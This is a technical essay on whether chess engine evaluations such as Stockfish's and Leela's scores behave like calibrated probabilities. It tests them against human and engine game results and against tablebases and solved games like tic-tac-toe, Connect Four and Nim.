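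To prove this, we can apply any strictly increasing function f (one where f(x) < f(y) whenever x < y) to the static evaluation of every position where the search stops, leaving the search tree unchanged. If White is to play one move earlier, and the moves were worth x₁, x₂ and so on, the old backed-up score was the largest of these numbers. The new score is the largest of f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on, which is f applied to the old maximum because f preserves order. The same holds for the smallest value when Black is to play. Repeating this step back to the present position shows that every new backed-up score is f applied to the old one. The best move therefore stays the best, and tied moves stay tied. Alpha-beta pruning also skips the same positions, since it relies only on comparisons.

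Strong play is not enough to show that an engine's scores are probabilities. In Shannon's example, the three moves had backed-up scores of +1, −7 and −6. Cubing every evaluation turns these into +1, −343 and −216, and White still plays the first move. The curve 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) turns the original scores into numbers that look like probabilities. If k is 0.1, the three moves get 0.52, 0.33 and 0.35. If k is 5, the first move gets 0.993 and the others get almost zero. The engine plays the same moves and wins the same number of games with either value of k, but at most one of the two sets of scores can be calibrated, whether to results or to true values.

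Regan likewise says that developers can change the scores an engine displays however they like without affecting its play, as long as the order stays the same. The University at Buffalo notes call this the flaw in Ban's argument. The objection doesn't undermine Ban's learning method, because an evaluation that predicts results well will usually also order positions well. But it does make the program's championships weaker evidence of what its scores mean. Gomboc and colleagues tuned eleven weights of a chess program's evaluation using order alone. They adjusted the weights to make the program's ranking of positions match that of human experts as closely as possible. The experts had sorted the positions into seven categories, from "Black has a decisive advantage" to "White has a decisive advantage". The tuned program performed as well as it had with weights set by hand.

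The proof covers pure minimax, and real engines depart from it. Many save time by skipping a move if its score is more than a fixed margin below the best so far. Cubing the scores changes what a margin of one pawn means, so the developers would have to convert the margins too. Gomboc and colleagues reply that developers set these margins by trial and error anyway.

Engines that average values, as AlphaZero does, depend more on the sizes of the numbers. Suppose a search finds values of 0.8 and 0.1 after one move, and 0.5 and 0.5 after another. The averages are 0.45 and 0.50, so the engine chooses the second move. Squaring the values keeps them in order but changes the averages to 0.325 and 0.25, so the engine now chooses the first. Good play by an averaging engine is therefore some evidence that the distances between its values are meaningful. It is not evidence of calibration, because halving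 every value would leave the order of the averages unchanged.

### Right about the win, but unable to win

Even if only the order of scores matters, ranking every win above every draw is not always enough for an engine. Guid and Bratko (2012) describe an example in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*. They tested Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated chess program of 2006, without tablebases in the ending of king and rook against a lone king. This is one of the first endings beginners learn, and White never needs more than 16 moves to force mate from a won position. When Rybka searched four or more single moves ahead, it gave every won position the same score, 4.92, unless its search found checkmate.

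Guid and Bratko had Rybka play 100 games from positions 16 moves from mate, against perfect defence from a tablebase. Searching ten single moves ahead, Rybka failed to win 19 games within the 50 moves the rules allow. The games it did win took 32 moves on average, twice as many as necessary. When it searched only two single moves ahead, its scores still differed between won positions and tended to rise as the game went on, and it won every game in considerably fewer moves. The two-move games began from randomly chosen positions, which are closer to mate on average, so the comparison is not exact. But a deeper search should not fail at all in such a simple ending. Later versions of Rybka did not have this fault.

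As a belief about the true value, 4.92 was right for most of each game, since the position was a win. It was a poor guide to choosing moves because every move that kept the win had the same score, and nothing led the program to drive the enemy king towards the edge. Guid and Bratko conclude that an evaluation has to guide play towards a win as well as maintain it. Under the fifty-move rule, a program that always had the exact true value, including the move count, would eventually win, since near the limit only moves that made progress would keep the win. Rybka could not search far enough ahead to detect the limit in time.

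Stockfish scores a tablebase win higher the closer it is to reaching it. The engine reports 200.00 when it reaches a won tablebase position and subtracts 0.01 for each single move it still needs to get there. A score of 199.50 therefore means that it has found a forced route of 50 single moves. Positions scored at 199.50 and 199.90 are both certain wins, so the difference between them only helps the engine make progress and does not reflect a difference in probability.

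### Winning from lost positions

In a lost position, accurate beliefs about the true value don't help in choosing a move, because every move loses. Engines that give *piece odds*, meaning they start the game without some of their own pieces, routinely play from such positions. Versions of Leela now do this very successfully against people.

Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports on a version of Leela that started without its queen while its opponent started without a knight. Nobody has proved that this position is lost, but Kaufman calls it "resignable", and few strong players would disagree. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games of blitz, in which each side had about three minutes. After 300 games, mostly against international masters, Leela had scored over 86%. Kaufman then allowed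 an extra second per move, and the bot played more than 400 further games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize, by 20 points to 14. The next best result was a 25–32 loss.

A sound estimate of the probability that Leela's starting position is a win for Leela with perfect play would be close to 0, while the forecast for a blitz game against a typical master is above 80%. The material count doesn't forecast results any better. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a queen at 9 points and a knight at 3, and estimates that each point of handicap lowers Leela's rating by about 70 points. The six-point handicap therefore lowers it by about 420, far less than the gap between the engine and most human opponents. Thinking time also matters, and Kaufman is sure that Leela's results would get worse with every minute added to the clock.

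Leela gets these results by making the game difficult for its opponent. It aims for closed positions in which the opponent can't easily use the extra material, and players who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on LessWrong, says with some uncertainty that the developers trained it against neural networks that imitate human players. The commenter adds that until recently it lacked *contempt*, the setting that allows for a weaker opponent, and that searching beyond about 1,000 positions made it play worse because it found refutations of its own best ideas. If that is right, a deeper search made the scores more accurate about perfect play but less useful for beating people. A trap that only a strong engine would avoid is a good choice against a human, but Leela would reject it after finding the right reply.

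The human in such a game has the opposite problem. She is a queen for a knight ahead and her evaluation looks excellent, but her opponent sees much more than she does. One proposal is for her to value a position conditional on its being reached, treating the opponent's choice to enter it as evidence. Suppose Leela sacrifices a rook, and the human thinks the resulting position is 90% likely to be a win for her. Leela will certainly play the sacrifice if it is sound, but only 5% of the time if it is unsound and Leela has good alternatives. The human's probability of a win should then fall from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.31. If Leela was losing anyway and would try an unsound sacrifice half the time, the same calculation gives about 0.82.

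The result is still a belief about the true value, but it depends on the opponent's skill and on the moves the opponent rejected earlier. This makes it very hard to compute, because the estimate for each position now depends on many other parts of the tree. A player might begin with positions where her estimate would hardly change, such as those where she can see a mate in one, and work outwards from there. If she could calculate the whole tree, she would already know the true value and would learn nothing more about it from her opponent's choices.

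## Testing scores against the results of games

I. J. Good proposed a simple rule for turning scores into forecasts. In his 1977 paper on dynamic probability, he conjectured that a position's score is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of winning rather than losing:

ln(P(win) / P(loss)) = c × score,

where c is a constant. Adding to the score then multiplies the odds. If an extra pawn triples them, an extra bishop worth 3.25 pawns multiplies them by 3^3.25, or about 35.5. From an otherwise equal position, the player with the extra pawn would win three out of four games that had a winner, and the player with the extra bishop about 36 out of 37.

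The rule does not determine how many games end in draws. Three wins and one loss fit it equally well in a match of 4 games with no draws and in a match of 400 games with 396 draws. Most games between strong engines are draws, so a usable forecast has to predict them too.

### Stockfish's two curves

Stockfish's win-draw-loss estimate comes from two S-shaped curves, one for wins and one for losses. Whatever the two leave over is the probability of a draw. If x is the engine's internal score, then

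W = 1 / (1 + exp((a − x) / b))

L = 1 / (1 + exp((a + x) / b))

D = 1 − W − L

The number a is the internal score at which the chance of winning is 50%, since exp(0) = 1 gives W = 1/2. The number b controls how gradually the chance rises around that score. When a is several times larger than b, W and L are both close to zero at x = 0, so nearly all games from positions with that score end in draws.

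Both a and b depend on how much material is left. The model adds up the values of both sides' pieces, using the same values as Shannon's formula but leaving out the kings, which gives 78 at the start of a game. Its reference point is 58, the total after, for example, the players have exchanged queens and one pawn each. Next Chess Move, a site that tests new versions of Stockfish, gives the fit of 1 September 2026 in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The developers used 109 million positions from 2.05 million games, and got a = 304 and b = 61 (rounded from 60.6) at material 58. Stockfish 19 was released on 5 September, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026).

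Before displaying a score, the engine divides it by a, so an internal score of 304 appears as +1.00. A displayed +0.50 is an internal 152, which gives W = 1 / (1 + exp(152 / 60.6)), or 7.5%. The same calculation gives the rest of this table for material 58:

| Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.05% | 53.7% |
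| +1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.004% | 75.0% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.001% | 96.2% |

Half a pawn thus hardly changes the likely result, while the next full pawn turns a probable draw into a probable win.

Good's conjecture holds approximately in the middle of this range. When W and L are both small, W is close to exp((x − a) / b) and L is close to exp(−(x + a) / b). The ratio W/L is then close to exp(2x / b), so the log-odds are approximately proportional to the score, as Good proposed. Well above +1.00, W is nearly 1 and can't grow much further while L keeps shrinking, so the log-odds rise only half as fast.

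In the table, however, a score of +0.50 multiplies the odds of winning rather than losing by about 140, far more than a factor of three. Stockfish almost never loses to itself from the better side of a position, so even a small advantage makes the ratio of wins to losses very large, although more than nine games in ten are still draws.

Under the formula, the same displayed score also corresponds to different chances of winning at different stages of a game. With all the pieces on the board, +0.50 corresponds to a 12% chance, and with only 17 points of material left it corresponds to 6%. At +1.00 the chance is 50% in both cases only because the developers define the unit that way. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* cites this dependence on material as evidence that the score alone is not enough to predict even the engine's own results.

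### The games behind the fit

The 2.05 million games come from the Stockfish project's routine testing, in which the developers play new versions against old ones. They fit the curves only to games between versions of almost equal strength. They also leave out positions with fewer than 17 points of material because, according to Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, including them made the fit less accurate for positions with more material. That update also restricted the data to games at the project's longer time limit, with the engine running on a single processor thread.

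The effective sample is smaller than 109 million positions because each game contributes about 53 positions on average, all with the same result. The University at Buffalo notes call it a statistical "swiz" to count such positions as independent. Two million games are still plenty to fit a formula with eight coefficients.

The choice of openings is a bigger concern. According to Stockfish's FAQ, top engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position or any balanced opening, so a test would need a huge number of games to detect a small improvement. The developers therefore start from openings that favour one side. The books they used for the September fit have names beginning with "UHO", for Unbalanced Human Openings. Pohl, who publishes collections under that name, takes every move from games between players rated at least 2200 and sorts the openings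 by an engine's evaluation of White's advantage.

Some of these openings are very lopsided. A user in the GitHub discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* played 1,000 games between two copies of Stockfish, one of which could search twice as many positions per move as the other. The favoured copy won 416, lost 122 and drew 462. The user estimated that in about a quarter of the openings, even this advantage was not enough to win the pair of games played from that opening. A developer replied that the project was monitoring the problem but saw no urgent need to change the book.

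As a result, only 50% of the positions in the September fit come from drawn games, far fewer than in games from balanced openings. This does no harm if the score and the material count capture everything relevant to the result, because positions that match on both would then have the same prospects whatever opening they came from. But suppose some positions at +0.50 have lasting advantages and win 12% of the time, while others have temporary advantages and win 2% of the time. If 55% of these positions have lasting advantages in games from an unbalanced book, the overall win rate is 0.55 × 12% + 0.45 × 2% = 7.5%. If only 20% do in games from ordinary openings, the win rate there is 4%, and a forecast of 7.5% is nearly double the true rate.

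This is the reference-class problem again, and computer chess enthusiasts recognized it when Stockfish first displayed these probabilities. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* pointed out that the probabilities depend on which features of a position the model uses and on the set of positions it is based on. The contributor treated match results as a substitute for true values that nobody can look up, although results between fallible players do not determine those values.

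### A unit that keeps changing

The link between +1.00 and a 50% chance of winning dates from November 2022. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) reproduces the developers' explanation that the neural network's scores had been growing from one release to the next. A 50% chance of winning a self-play game corresponded to a score of 1.13 in June 2020 and 1.67 by July 2022. The developers have to refit the model from time to time to keep the 50% point at +1.00.

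Scores from different versions are therefore hard to compare. A contributor to another forum thread, *The trouble with UHO*, recalls that a clean extra pawn scored more than 2.5 in Stockfish 15 and expects it to score about 1.3 in version 15.1. The contributor adds that 0.70 was close to a winning advantage in older engines but only a good opening edge in Stockfish 15.

The September 2026 update was unusually large. It lowered the value of *a* from 385 to 304, so a position previously displayed at +0.78 now appears at about +1.00. The patch changes only the displayed scores and probabilities, not how the engine plays.

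The displayed probabilities must have been badly wrong just before the update. In the test games from the last ten days of August, players won about half the time from positions with an internal score of 304. If the old model, with a = 385, also had a b of about 61, it would have given these positions a winning chance of 1 / (1 + exp(81 / 61)), or 21%. An engine's forecasts can become miscalibrated when its network changes, even if the new network plays better.

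### What people make of an advantage

Lichess converts Stockfish's scores with a single curve:

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

Despite the name, the result is an expected score, not a chance of winning. At +1.00 the human curve gives 59%, compared with 75% for Stockfish playing itself, and it doesn't reach 75% until about +3.00. The two curves cross between +0.50 and +1.00. At +0.50 the human curve gives 54.6%, slightly more than Stockfish's 53.7%. People both win and lose many more games from small advantages than engines do.

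*Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) is an account by the programmer who fitted the curve. It explains that the site had previously used a formula chosen by hand. He took games from June 2022 in which both players were rated at least 2300 and had at least eight minutes each. He left out abandoned games, quick draws or losses, and games that ended by forfeit on time. Excluding time forfeits removes one common way to lose a won position. This left 75,000 data points.

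For tournament chess, Kenneth Regan fitted a curve to more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated within ten points of 2000. In *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (2016) he uses the formula

expected score = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + exp(−B × score)),

with scores in pawns from Stockfish 7. B, the steepness, is 0.89. A is about 0.025, and it keeps the curve from ever reaching 0% or 100%. Players in hopeless positions still took about 2.5% of the points, which could mean one win in 40 games or one draw in 20. Regan also found that the player whose turn it is scores 2–3 percentage points less at every evaluation, apparently because that player has the first chance to blunder. He corrects for this by counting each position once from each side.

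The curve passes almost exactly through the averages for groups of 100 or more positions. Regan compares it to a natural law, though he notes that the fit is close partly because many similar positions from the same games are counted. The curve also makes Good's factor of three look reasonable for players of this strength. At +1.00 they score 70%. If a fifth of those games are draws, the side ahead wins 60% and loses 20%, which is odds of three to one.

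Grandmasters should score better with the same advantage. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on Lichess, started from about 4,500 classical games and kept those in which at least one player was rated above 2500 and the two ratings were less than 50 points apart. It fitted the same kind of curve as Lichess but got a coefficient of 0.007545, which makes the curve about twice as steep. Above +3.00 this curve overestimates the grandmasters' results, because even they sometimes spoil won positions. A curve based on the arctangent, which approaches its limit more slowly, fits better.

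The table gives the expected score on each of the four curves:

| Displayed score | Stockfish self-play, 2026 | Grandmasters, classical | Players rated 2000, Regan | Players rated 2300 online, Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 54% | 59% | 60% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 75% | 68% | 70% | 59% |
| +2.00 | 99.7% | 82% | 84% | 68% |
| +3.00 | over 99.9% | 91% | 91% | 75% |

The columns of the table probably use different units, which would explain why club players appear to convert advantages slightly better than grandmasters. They are unlikely to be better at it, since Regan found with a single engine that stronger players convert the same score more reliably. Regan's scores come from Stockfish 7, which predates the neural network. The Lichess data come from the summer of 2022, when Stockfish's scores were inflated. A position scored +1.00 after the change that November would have scored somewhere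 between 1.34, the figure for April, and 1.67 that summer. At those scores the Lichess curve gives 62% to 65%, so part of the gap between online players and the other groups may come from the unit, not from their play.

Regan could not find a fixed factor for converting scores between two engines, even when they analysed the same games and each engine's scores followed a nearly perfect curve at each rating level. For players rated 2000, Komodo 10's curve was about 5% steeper than Stockfish 7's, which suggested that multiplying Komodo's scores by 1.046 would put them on Stockfish's scale. But at other rating levels the ratio of the two slopes varied between 0.96 and 1.06. One clue was that Komodo scored 48,693 positions at exactly 0.00 and Stockfish only 43,176, so the engines did not rate all the same positions as completely level. A smooth curve through averages reveals little about such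 differences because it does not show how many positions lie at each score.

### Leela's three probabilities

Stockfish computes its win, draw and loss probabilities from a score and a material count. Two positions with the same score and material therefore get the same chance of a draw, however different they are to play. Leela's neural network outputs the three probabilities directly. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains that its earlier networks, like AlphaZero, produced only an expected score, while all networks since July 2019 have predicted each result separately.

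In one example of the engine's output, White has a 39.5% chance of winning, a 32.4% chance of drawing and a 28.1% chance of losing. The expected score is 39.5% plus half of 32.4%, or 55.7%. A position with an 11.4% chance of winning, an 88.6% chance of drawing and no chance of losing has the same expected score, but a player who must win the last game of a match should much prefer the first position.

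LCZero illustrates the difference with two drawn games from the final of TCEC, the main championship for chess engines. In one, Stockfish scored every position from move 22 onwards at 0.00, while Leela gave both sides good winning chances and put the probability of a draw below 50% until move 50. In the other, Leela rated a draw as likely from early on. The games show that Leela's output can distinguish two kinds of level position, but not that its probabilities were accurate. An engine that had forecast a near-certain draw throughout would have had a better Brier score than Leela, because both games were drawn.

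The raw probabilities seem to include too few draws for strong play. According to the 2023 post by Lc0, recent strong networks give the starting position a draw probability of about 58%, whereas engines of similar strength now draw almost every game from there. The network learned from training games in which the program sometimes chose moves at random to add variety, although the developers have adjusted the amount of randomness and corrected the training data for the blunders it caused. A draw probability of 58% can match the results of the training games and still be far too low for a championship match.

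### Beyond the fitted games

A curve fitted to a set of results will usually be close to calibrated on those same results, so that calibration is weak evidence about the scores. Stockfish's developers refitted its model in 2021 and called the fit to the data "quite good" (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210628-1913*, 2021). A good fit shows that two S-shaped curves suited those games, but not how accurate the forecasts would be with other players.

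*Isotonic regression* finds the rising step function that best fits the game results, without assuming any particular curve. Its forecasts depend only on the order of the scores, so if an engine cubed all its scores, the method would give the same positions the same probabilities. The calibration comes from the regression, and the order of the scores determines how much resolution the forecasts can have.

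Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, used isotonic regression to study how much a player gains from a few secret engine moves. The players were copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500. Keren refitted the engine's expected scores separately for each move number, using the results of these games, because the refitted values worked better than the original ones for deciding when to cheat. He then compared how the weakened engines and people rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess fared after White reached the same refitted advantage:

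| Refitted expected score | Engines, move 15 | People, move 15 | Engines, move 30 | People, move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The people scored lower than the engines in every row, by about 0.08 on average over all the advantages Keren tested. The two groups had the same nominal ratings, so matching ratings is not enough to make a forecast for engines apply to people. Keren attributes the gap to human calculation errors and time pressure. The engines' results also differ from the refitted values. They are lower at move 15 and mostly higher at move 30 when the advantage is large. Both groups converted advantages better later in the game, so a curve that ignores the stage of the game would overestimate results early and underestimate them late.

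The time limit can affect results even more than the stage of the game. *How Opening Advantages Translate into Results in Online Games* examined 3,000 Lichess games for each combination of rating level and time limit, using the engine's score at move 10. Players rated 1200 with one minute each scored only about 60% when they were +6.00 ahead, roughly a rook and a pawn, whereas the Lichess formula gives 90%. For players rated 1200 or 1600, results improved almost linearly as the advantage grew. Results first clearly levelled off among players rated around 2000. For players rated 2400, they levelled off at 85–90% in games of three or five minutes without added time, because some players ran out of time in won positions.

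*How the Evaluation and Clock impact Results of Blitz Games* looked at how the time left on the clock affected results in three-minute games, using positions where both players had similar amounts of time. With two or three minutes left, the exact time made little difference. For players rated 2200 with less than five seconds left, results hardly differed between objectively winning and losing positions. A forecast based on the score alone averages over these situations, so even if it is right overall, it can be wrong at almost every moment of a particular game.

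The same author found a departure from the curve that is unrelated to the clock. At a score of about −0.50, White did much worse than the formula predicts, and worse than the results at +0.50 would suggest by symmetry. White begins the game with a small advantage, so a White player who has fallen slightly behind has probably made more mistakes than the opponent and may go on making them. The score doesn't include this information about the players because it describes only the position.

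Some engine makers have advertised evaluations calibrated to human results, including the makers of Houdini, one of the strongest engines of the 2010s. Regan reports in *Sliding-Scale Problems* that Houdini's evaluations did not match his data from slower games at any rating level. The advertised figures may still have been accurate for the fast games that engine developers mostly use, but a user analysing a tournament game could not have told from the score alone that they might not apply to slower games.

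The most careful test of individual positions is *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, which examines whether positions that Stockfish scores as level produce level results between people. It covers 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 0.10 of zero in a deep search, and which Lichess players reached 16.1 million times in October 2025. For each position, the study compared White's results with those predicted from the players' ratings and the time limit. It then split the players' accounts into two separate groups and checked whether a position that favoured White in one group also did so in the other.

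Positions where White scored better in the first group usually also favored White in the second. After the study removed differences between whole opening families, each extra point in White's score in the first group went with about 0.69 extra points in the second. If the differences had been due to chance, that figure would have been near zero. It was 0.94 for the most popular positions, where the measurements are least noisy, and the pattern reappeared in games from June 2026. The side with the worse results also spent longer thinking.

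These differences might be due to the players who choose a position, since someone who enters a particular line may know it better than their rating suggests. The study can't rule this out, but an experiment that assigned positions at random could test it. Either way, the typical deviation is only about 1.8 percentage points. Replacing a forecast of 50% with the correct 51.8% would reduce the squared error by only about 0.0003 on average. For the 1200-rated players who were +6.00 ahead in one-minute games, replacing the formula's 90% with the observed 60% would reduce it by 0.09, nearly three hundred times as much.

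## Testing scores against proven values

Game results cannot show whether a score is right about a position's true value, because groups of positions with the same results can contain very different shares of true wins. A direct test needs solved positions, and tablebases provide plenty of them. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, the seven-piece files take up only 18.4 terabytes.

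To run the test, a researcher would turn off the engine's access to these files, record its scores for a large sample of positions, group the positions by score and count the true wins in each group. Plotting each group's share of wins against the forecast gives a *reliability curve*, which is a straight diagonal line if the engine is calibrated to true values.

Nobody seems to have published such a curve for a chess engine. Researchers have counted how often engines choose wrong moves in solved endgames, which is a different test. They have measured errors in the values themselves only in smaller games.

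### Wrong moves in chess endgames

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on nine endgames with three or four pieces. They used every legal won or drawn position in which at least one move would spoil the result, including about 20.6 million positions with four pieces. A move counted as a mistake only if it changed the true value, so taking longer to win was not a mistake.

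Without search, the move to which Leela's strong network gave the highest probability was a mistake in 0.23% of the four-piece positions. With 400 passes of tree search, there were 714 mistakes in the four-piece positions, or about one in 29,000, and none in the three-piece positions. A network with only 60 training updates was wrong 10% of the time without search and 0.8% of the time with it.

These figures count moves, and Leela's network has separate outputs for moves and values, so the figures without search contain no information about its values. The figures with search are indirect evidence about the values, because the search averages the values it finds. But a search can choose correctly as long as the winning move gets the highest average, even if that average is far from 1.

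Leela's network had a higher error rate in unusual positions. In the queen against rook ending, only 3.4% of positions were draws, and the network alone made mistakes in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. It also made mistakes more often in positions whose distance from mate was uncommon.

Haque and colleagues give the network's values for four positions where the network or the search went wrong. In each, one move keeps the win and another allows a draw, so the correct values are 1 and 0.

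| Value after the winning move | Value after the drawing move | What Leela played |
|---|---|---|
| 0.348 | 0.007 | The winning move, after a few passes |
| 0.271 | 0.283 | The drawing move at first, then the winning move |
| 0.105 | 0.146 | The drawing move until about 2,700 passes |
| 0.850 | 0.914 | The drawing move until about 12,000 passes |

The last position also had a second winning move, which the network valued at only 0.386. If we ignore the small chance of a loss, a value of 0.914 is a 91% forecast of a win, but the position with that value was a draw.

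One such miss does not show that the network is miscalibrated. If its values are calibrated, about nine in every hundred positions valued at 0.914 are draws, and a search of 20 million positions for mistakes will find some of them. Finding out whether the proportion is nine in a hundred or thirty would require counting the draws among all the positions with that value. Haque and colleagues list the accuracy of the values among questions for future work.

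In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared the two engines on some 18 million positions with three to five pieces, again counting moves that changed the true value. Without search, Stockfish made such a mistake in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. A search of 400 positions removed most of the mistakes in the four groups where they tried it. They limited Stockfish to a rating of 2850, its highest setting for playing below full strength, so the comparison is probably unfair to Stockfish.

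They also came a little closer to testing scores by measuring how many centipawns the engines lost through their mistakes in four-piece endings. The average was −408 in positions where only Leela erred and +282 where only Stockfish did. They concluded that Leela judges its bad positions more accurately, but the figures give this little support, since the standard deviations are 1,739 and 1,476 and the two averages have opposite signs. A loss in centipawns also compares two engine scores, neither of which is a true value.

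Knowing the true values of endgame positions adds little to an engine's results. In the September 2025 forum thread *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski relays a test in which Stockfish without tablebases played 38,184 games against a copy with the true values in memory. The copy without them scored 49.74%, which is about 1.8 rating points worse, with a margin of error of 1.5. Another contributor thought the tables covered only six pieces. Either Stockfish already plays these endings well enough, or most games are decided before they arise. In both cases, its evaluation scores could still be far from calibrated.

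### Good moves with bad scores

An engine can find the winning move and still give a score that poorly predicts the result. *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* (Silver, 2022) describes an eight-piece position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black can force mate in 370 moves. Only one move wins. An engine with six-piece tablebases found it within a minute on a modern laptop, but scored Black as only slightly better.

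This example is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because a win that long almost certainly runs into the fifty-move rule, which would make the position a draw in a real game. The cautious score may have been correct for real chess and wrong only for the version of the game used to compute the tables.

Forced mates also provide true values, and they occur with any number of pieces on the board. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess-playing neural network on a puzzle in which a queen sacrifice forces mate. Before the sacrifice, the network gave the side to move a 12.3% chance of winning and an 82.3% chance of losing. After the sacrifice, it gave the same side a 100% chance of winning. A position with a winning move is a win, so the two estimates contradict each other.

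*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela where White could force mate in five, starting with a quiet rook move. Leela's network gave White a 63.5% chance after that move and a 64.5% chance after a rook check that does not force the mate. Leela had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. According to Zhou and Riis, a conventional alpha-beta engine would find it almost immediately.

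Cases like these prove that large errors occur, but not how often. Puzzles are a particularly bad sample for testing calibration, because people select them for their hidden wins. Among puzzles that a network scored at 12%, nearly all would be wins, even if only 12% of all positions with that score were wins.

### Small games with every value known

In small solved games, researchers can compare a program's values with the true ones. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes an AlphaZero-style program trained on tic-tac-toe, where the researchers could check every legal position. The program quickly learned to draw against a perfect opponent, the best possible result, but many of its network's values were still badly wrong.

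The error is the squared difference between the network's value and the true one. Calling a won position a certain loss gives an error of (1 − (−1))² = 4. Children can master this game, but in about 4% of all positions the error was above 3, which means the network confidently gave a won position a value below −0.73 or a lost one a value above +0.73.

The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never reached during training. A program that plays well avoids positions that follow from bad moves, so it learns little about them, and its good results hide this weakness. When Grupen and colleagues started the training games from random positions instead, errors above 3 disappeared.

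Whether the values count as calibrated therefore depends on how the test weights positions. The confident mistakes hardly affect the result if each position counts as often as it occurs in the program's own games, but they affect it a great deal if every legal position counts once.

The problem also appeared in larger games. Grupen and colleagues had a trained program play 100,000 games, choosing the move it rated lowest at every turn so that it would reach unfamiliar positions. In Connect Four they collected 52,768 late positions with a squared error above 1, and the average error among them was 2.36. This count doesn't show how common such errors are, because they searched for errors and kept only those. In a four-by-four version of tic-tac-toe, they found more than 10,000 positions on which three separately trained networks all made large errors. Agreement between programs trained in the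 same way is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compares two ways of learning values. An AlphaZero-style network learns from the final result of each game. The paper's alternative, approximate value iteration, looks one move ahead and trains the network's value for the present position towards its own value for the best next position. In effect, it applies one step of backward induction at a time.

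They tested both methods against perfect solvers, on 1,500 Connect Four positions from random play and 445 Hex positions on a seven-by-seven board. (In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and draws are impossible.) They separately measured the average distance between a network's value and the true value, how much true value its chosen moves lost, and its results in whole games.

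Value iteration gave more accurate values than AlphaZero in both Connect Four and Hex, however much AlphaZero searched during training. In head-to-head play, a value-iteration program that looked only one move ahead played an AlphaZero program that made 512 passes of search per move. The value-iteration program averaged −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 to +1. AlphaZero did slightly better in Connect Four because its search made up for its less accurate values. When Boige and colleagues put the values from value iteration into AlphaZero's search and changed nothing else, the search made fewer errors in both games.

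Part of AlphaZero's measured error comes from what its network is trained to predict. The network learns the average result of self-play games in which the program sometimes tries exploratory moves, and that average can differ from the true value even when the network has learned it perfectly. Value iteration, by contrast, is designed to estimate the true value.

Boige and colleagues used the absolute difference between the two values, which can reward overconfidence. Suppose six out of ten similar Hex positions are wins (1) and four are losses (−1). A calibrated network gives each of them 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and its average absolute error is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.96. A network that gives all ten a value of 1 has an average error of 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. Under squared error, which Grupen and colleagues used, the calibrated network has the lower error, 0.96 compared with 1.60. So the values from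 value iteration were closer to the truth on average, but they may not have been better calibrated.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests only the program's choice of moves. In 60 full games of Connect Four, the AlphaZero program chose a move that the solver rated best on 78.5% of its turns. In 56 randomly reached positions, it did so 58.9% of the time. The gap fits the finding that such programs are most reliable in positions like those from their own games, although with only 56 positions the second figure could easily be off by 13 points.

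The solver prefers quicker wins and slower losses, so some of the moves that Kong and colleagues count as misses probably preserved the position's true value. They also added the solver's best moves to the training data, which raised the two figures to 84.9% and 76.8%, but each of the 60 games contained at least one mistake.

### A game with a short formula

In Nim, anyone who knows the rule about binary columns can work out the true value of a position in seconds. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on versions with five, six and seven piles, where the piles start with 1, 3, 5 matches and so on. They counted how often the network's value had the right sign, positive if the player to move can win and negative if that player must lose. They checked every position with five piles and a random sample of 10,000 for each of the larger games.

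The share of won positions in the table follows from the formula.

| Piles | Positions | Won for the player to move | Network's value has the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 92.5% | Above 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 93.6% | About 50% |

Both results look worse next to the third column than they do in Zhou and Riis's account, which treats the 90% as a success and the 50% as random guessing. With five piles, the largest pile can have ten sizes, and eight of them are seven matches or fewer. For each of those eight, exactly one of the eight possible sizes for the second-largest pile makes every binary column even, whatever the other piles contain. If the largest pile has eight or nine matches, none does. The player to move therefore loses in 0.8 × 1/8 = 10% of positions, so always answering "win" would also be right 90% of the time. With seven piles, always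 answering "win" would be right about 94% of the time if the sample was typical, while the network was right half the time.

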